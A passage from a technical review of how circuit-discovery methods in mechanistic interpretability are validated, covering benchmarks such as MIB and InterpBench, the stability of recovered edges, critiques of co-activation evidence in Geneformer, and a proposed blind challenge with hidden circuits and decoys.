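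A more basic problem is that faithfulness is measured for a whole set of edges, not for each edge. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) applied two versions of EAP-IG to the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and got circuits with 28 and 10 edges. Based on the reported overlap, the circuits shared only three edges. One disagreed with the full model on 19% of prompts and the other on 20%, so this test gives almost no reason to prefer either set.

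### Sources of known edges

Hand-found circuits such as the one for IOI are the most realistic gold standard because they come from real trained models, but they are also the least certain. Researchers found the IOI circuit by patching, so a patching method that reproduces it may make the same mistakes. Hand-found circuits may also omit true edges, like the gold standards for gene networks.

In a compiled model, the correct edges are known. Tracr, a compiler DeepMind released in 2023, turns a short program into transformer weights, so the program determines which components must communicate. But compiled weights look little like trained ones. A compiled model can give each variable its own directions in the residual stream, so a method could do well on Tracr models and still fail on trained models, where superposition causes interference.

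InterpBench consists of 86 small transformers with known circuits. Yin and colleagues describe these models as semi-synthetic. Its developers trained each model to carry out a chosen algorithm in chosen components, which gives more natural weights than compiling the algorithm into a transformer does. The circuits are still small and deliberately designed, so they may lack the backup components and parallel routes of a large language model.

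MIB uses four ordinary language models (GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B) and a fifth model that Mueller and colleagues trained to perform IOI with a known circuit. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, which they chose because interpretability researchers had hardly studied them. Nobody knows the true circuits in the four ordinary models, so MIB scores inferred circuits in them by faithfulness. For the fifth model, it reports the ROC AUC over edges.

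| Method | Edge ROC AUC, known circuit | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Exact edge patching, which measures the effect of each edge instead of estimating it, has the best CMD in the table and the worst edge score. Its ROC AUC of 0.28 means it usually ranked true edges below false ones. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow, and that testing edges one at a time may miss the effects of changing several together. Because the two scores come from different models, they show that a good CMD on one model doesn't guarantee correct edges on another, but not that faithfulness and edge accuracy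 conflict.

Information flow routes is the entry closest to a co-activation method. It scores an edge by how similar the sender's output is to the receiver's input, and needs no intervention. It matched EAP-IG with inputs at finding edges but produced much less faithful circuits. The edge column is based on a single known circuit, so small differences in it mean little. Random scores should average 0.5 but got 0.44 here.

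A shared task later in 2025 tested eight newer circuit-finding methods from three teams on the same benchmark (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One team averaged the edge scores of four methods, which raised the CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG with inputs. Another resampled the data and kept only edges whose estimated effect had a consistent sign. A third method, which scores whole paths, had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen, not far from the 0.72 of random circuits. As in DREAM5, averaging helped and the best method varied between networks. But Arad and colleagues give no edge scores for any of the new methods, so their results don't show whether the improved circuits contain more true edges.

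### Do the same edges come back?

If there is one correct circuit, a method that finds different edges each time it runs can't be right every time. Méloux and colleagues measured how consistent the edges were, using the Jaccard similarity between circuits. They ran EAP-IG on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and repeated the search on 100 random resamples of the prompts. The average similarity was 0.56, at which two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. The average was 0.80 when they reworded the prompts instead, and 0.79 when they drew new data sets.

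Changing the settings lowered similarity more. The two greater-than circuits with three edges in common came from the same model, and their settings differed only in how the method combined scores across prompts and which replacement values it used. Their similarity was 0.086. This is low partly because of their sizes, since circuits of 10 and 28 edges can't have a similarity above 0.36.

Such instability may arise because an edge's effect really varies between prompts or because the method estimates it badly. Méloux and colleagues separated the two in GPT-2 small by ablating every edge to measure its effect exactly. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's estimates it often exceeded the mean, so the approximation added a lot of noise.

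Variation of the first kind may not be a serious problem. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of 5% of the mean. Strong edges should then persist across resamples, while edges close to the cut-off appear in only some of them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure counts all edges equally and could miss a stable core. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average similarity across at least 100 resamples exceeds 0.8.

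Better estimates can help. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares two methods, EAP-IG and CEAP, on four samples of 1,000 prompts per task. CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's and about as faithful. The paper also reports that different prompt templates activate distinct circuits, so mixing templates can make a method look less stable than it is.

Circuits that look different may also do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) divided a task's inputs into bands, found circuits for each band, and tested them on the others. In five models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, EAP-IG circuits were at most 4.6 percentage points more accurate on their own band. The choice of method mattered far more, since ACDC circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy in the four larger models, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2–15%.

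Méloux and colleagues doubt that a unique correct circuit always exists. If either of two components can do a job, a circuit with either one may be faithful, which is a good reason not to treat one published circuit as the complete truth. Researchers can still measure an individual edge's effect exactly, because that effect is definite for a given prompt and replacement value.

### A validation without shared edges

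*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) presents what looks like strong evidence for co-activation. Kendiukhov ablated 120 SAE features in Geneformer, 30 in each of four layers, and measured how features in all later layers changed across 200 cells. Kendiukhov counted an edge if the average change was more than half a standard deviation and had the same sign in over 70% of cells. This produced 52,116 edges, which represent total effects.

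Kendiukhov then compared the targets of these edges with those of the PMI graph from the earlier Geneformer study. Between 91% and 95% of the features that responded to an ablation were also co-activation targets. Kendiukhov concludes that this "validates both methods" and that co-activation captures genuine information flow.

The overlap is the number of features that are targets in both graphs, divided by the number of ablation targets. If the two graphs were unrelated, the expected overlap would be the share of all features that are co-activation targets, which is very high.

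| Layers | Co-activation targets | Chance, all 4,608 features | Chance, live features only | Observed overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 5 | 4,101 | 89.0% | 89.6% | 90.6% |
| 5 → 11 | 4,369 | 94.8% | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| 11 → 17 | 4,205 | 91.3% | 91.8% | 91.7% |

The fourth column leaves out features that were never active in a test sample, because they can't be targets of either method. The counts come from Kendiukhov's earlier study. With this baseline, two of the three overlaps are slightly below chance. The other is 1 percentage point above chance, which is about 1.2 standard deviations for the 1,113 ablation targets.

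Even a much higher overlap would not have validated any edges, because the two graphs shared no source features. If ablating feature A changes feature X, and a different feature, B, is co-active with X, then X is a target in both graphs and counts towards the overlap. But one graph contains the edge from A to X and the other the edge from B to X. Kendiukhov reports the lack of shared sources and explains that the two studies chose their sources by different criteria.

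A proper comparison would check whether each ablated feature's co-activation partners respond to the ablation more often than other features with similar activation rates. This should be possible for most of the 120 ablated features, since nearly every feature in the earlier study had strong partners. The existing ablations could provide the ground truth for this test.

Kendiukhov also converted the edges into predictions about genes and compared them with experiments that reduced gene expression in cells. The predicted direction was right for 56.4% of 282,250 gene pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This tests whether the model has learned how cells work, but an edge can exist in Geneformer even if the genes it concerns don't affect each other.

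### Baselines that know nothing about pairs

Kendiukhov's February 2026 study of attention-derived gene networks has much stronger controls than the ablation study. It used Geneformer's attention weights to predict which genes would respond to a reduction in another gene's expression. In 280 such experiments on leukaemia cells, attention had an ROC AUC of 0.704 and plain correlation had 0.703.

Attention and correlation both score clearly above chance, but so does a measure that ignores the perturbed gene altogether. Ranking genes by how much their expression normally varies scored 0.88. Some genes respond to almost any disturbance, so a method can score well by identifying those genes, even if it can't detect which gene affects which. A model that combined three such properties of single genes scored 0.895. Adding attention changed this score by −0.0004, and adding correlation changed it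 by −0.002.

In retinal cells, attention did score higher than correlation (0.747 versus 0.658), but variance alone again scored higher than both (0.866). Kendiukhov also matched each responding gene with five that did not respond but had similar average expression, variance and dropout rates. Attention still separated the two groups to some extent, with an ROC AUC of 0.609, but again added nothing beyond the single-gene properties.

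Kendiukhov concludes that attention captures co-expression, but no regulation that simpler methods couldn't infer. A comparison of the edges with a database of known regulation supports this. Attention matched the database better than chance, but lost about 76% of that advantage after Kendiukhov removed what expression levels could explain.

The study then tested whether the model's predictions depend on the attention heads that best match known regulation. Removing the top 50 of Geneformer's 324 heads did not significantly lower the ROC AUC (0.704 to 0.701), while removing 20 random heads lowered it significantly, to 0.697. The top heads were still active, since removing them changed the model's outputs far more than removing the same number of random heads.

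Related experiments on these models tested whether the effects of patching components separately sum to the effect of patching them all together. In 10 of 16 comparisons, the two differed by more than measurement noise could explain. The median lower bound on this gap was 72.5% of the total effect. Ranking components by their separate effects can therefore put them in the wrong order. It is unknown whether the gap is as large in language models.

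### A blind test for circuit methods

A four-part, DREAM-style challenge on newly trained transformers would be a more convincing test of circuit methods. Teams would receive the weights but not the list of edges.

**Hidden edges.** Hiding only the test prompts prevents a method from memorising names or answers, but developers can still adjust the method until it reproduces a circuit they already know.

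The models should contain common-input decoys, which are pairs of components that respond to the same words without affecting each other. The organisers could confirm that the components don't affect each other by patching the path between them. If there were as many decoys as true edges, and the two groups had the same correlations, a method that relied only on correlation would have an expected precision of 50% on these pairs. A second set of decoys could be pairs of components that affect each other only through a third.

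The chance baseline should come from random lists that give each component the same number of edges as the submitted list does. This can make a large difference. In Kendiukhov's gene networks, attention scored 0.76 against known regulation, but randomised networks that kept each transcription factor's number of targets scored 0.69. The organisers should also report how well a method would do by ranking individual components rather than pairs.

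Developers should tune their settings on one group of models and submit results for another. The models in the second group should vary in size and wiring, and some should have backup components.

Published tests meet some of these requirements.

| Test | Hidden edges | Common-input decoys | Chance baseline | New networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM5, gene networks | yes | none added deliberately | yes | yes |
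| Mueller and colleagues, language models | no, only prompts | no | yes, random circuits | no, public models |
| Yin and colleagues, InterpBench | no, known circuits | no | no, compared with other methods | no, public models |
| Kendiukhov, gene responses | no, public data | partly, matched genes | yes | partly, other cell types |

O'Neill and Bui partly met the last requirement by using the same settings for three tasks, although they scored heads rather than edges. MIB would be the easiest of these tests to extend. Its leaderboard already accepts a score for every edge in a model, so the organisers could add hidden circuits and decoys without asking teams to submit anything new.
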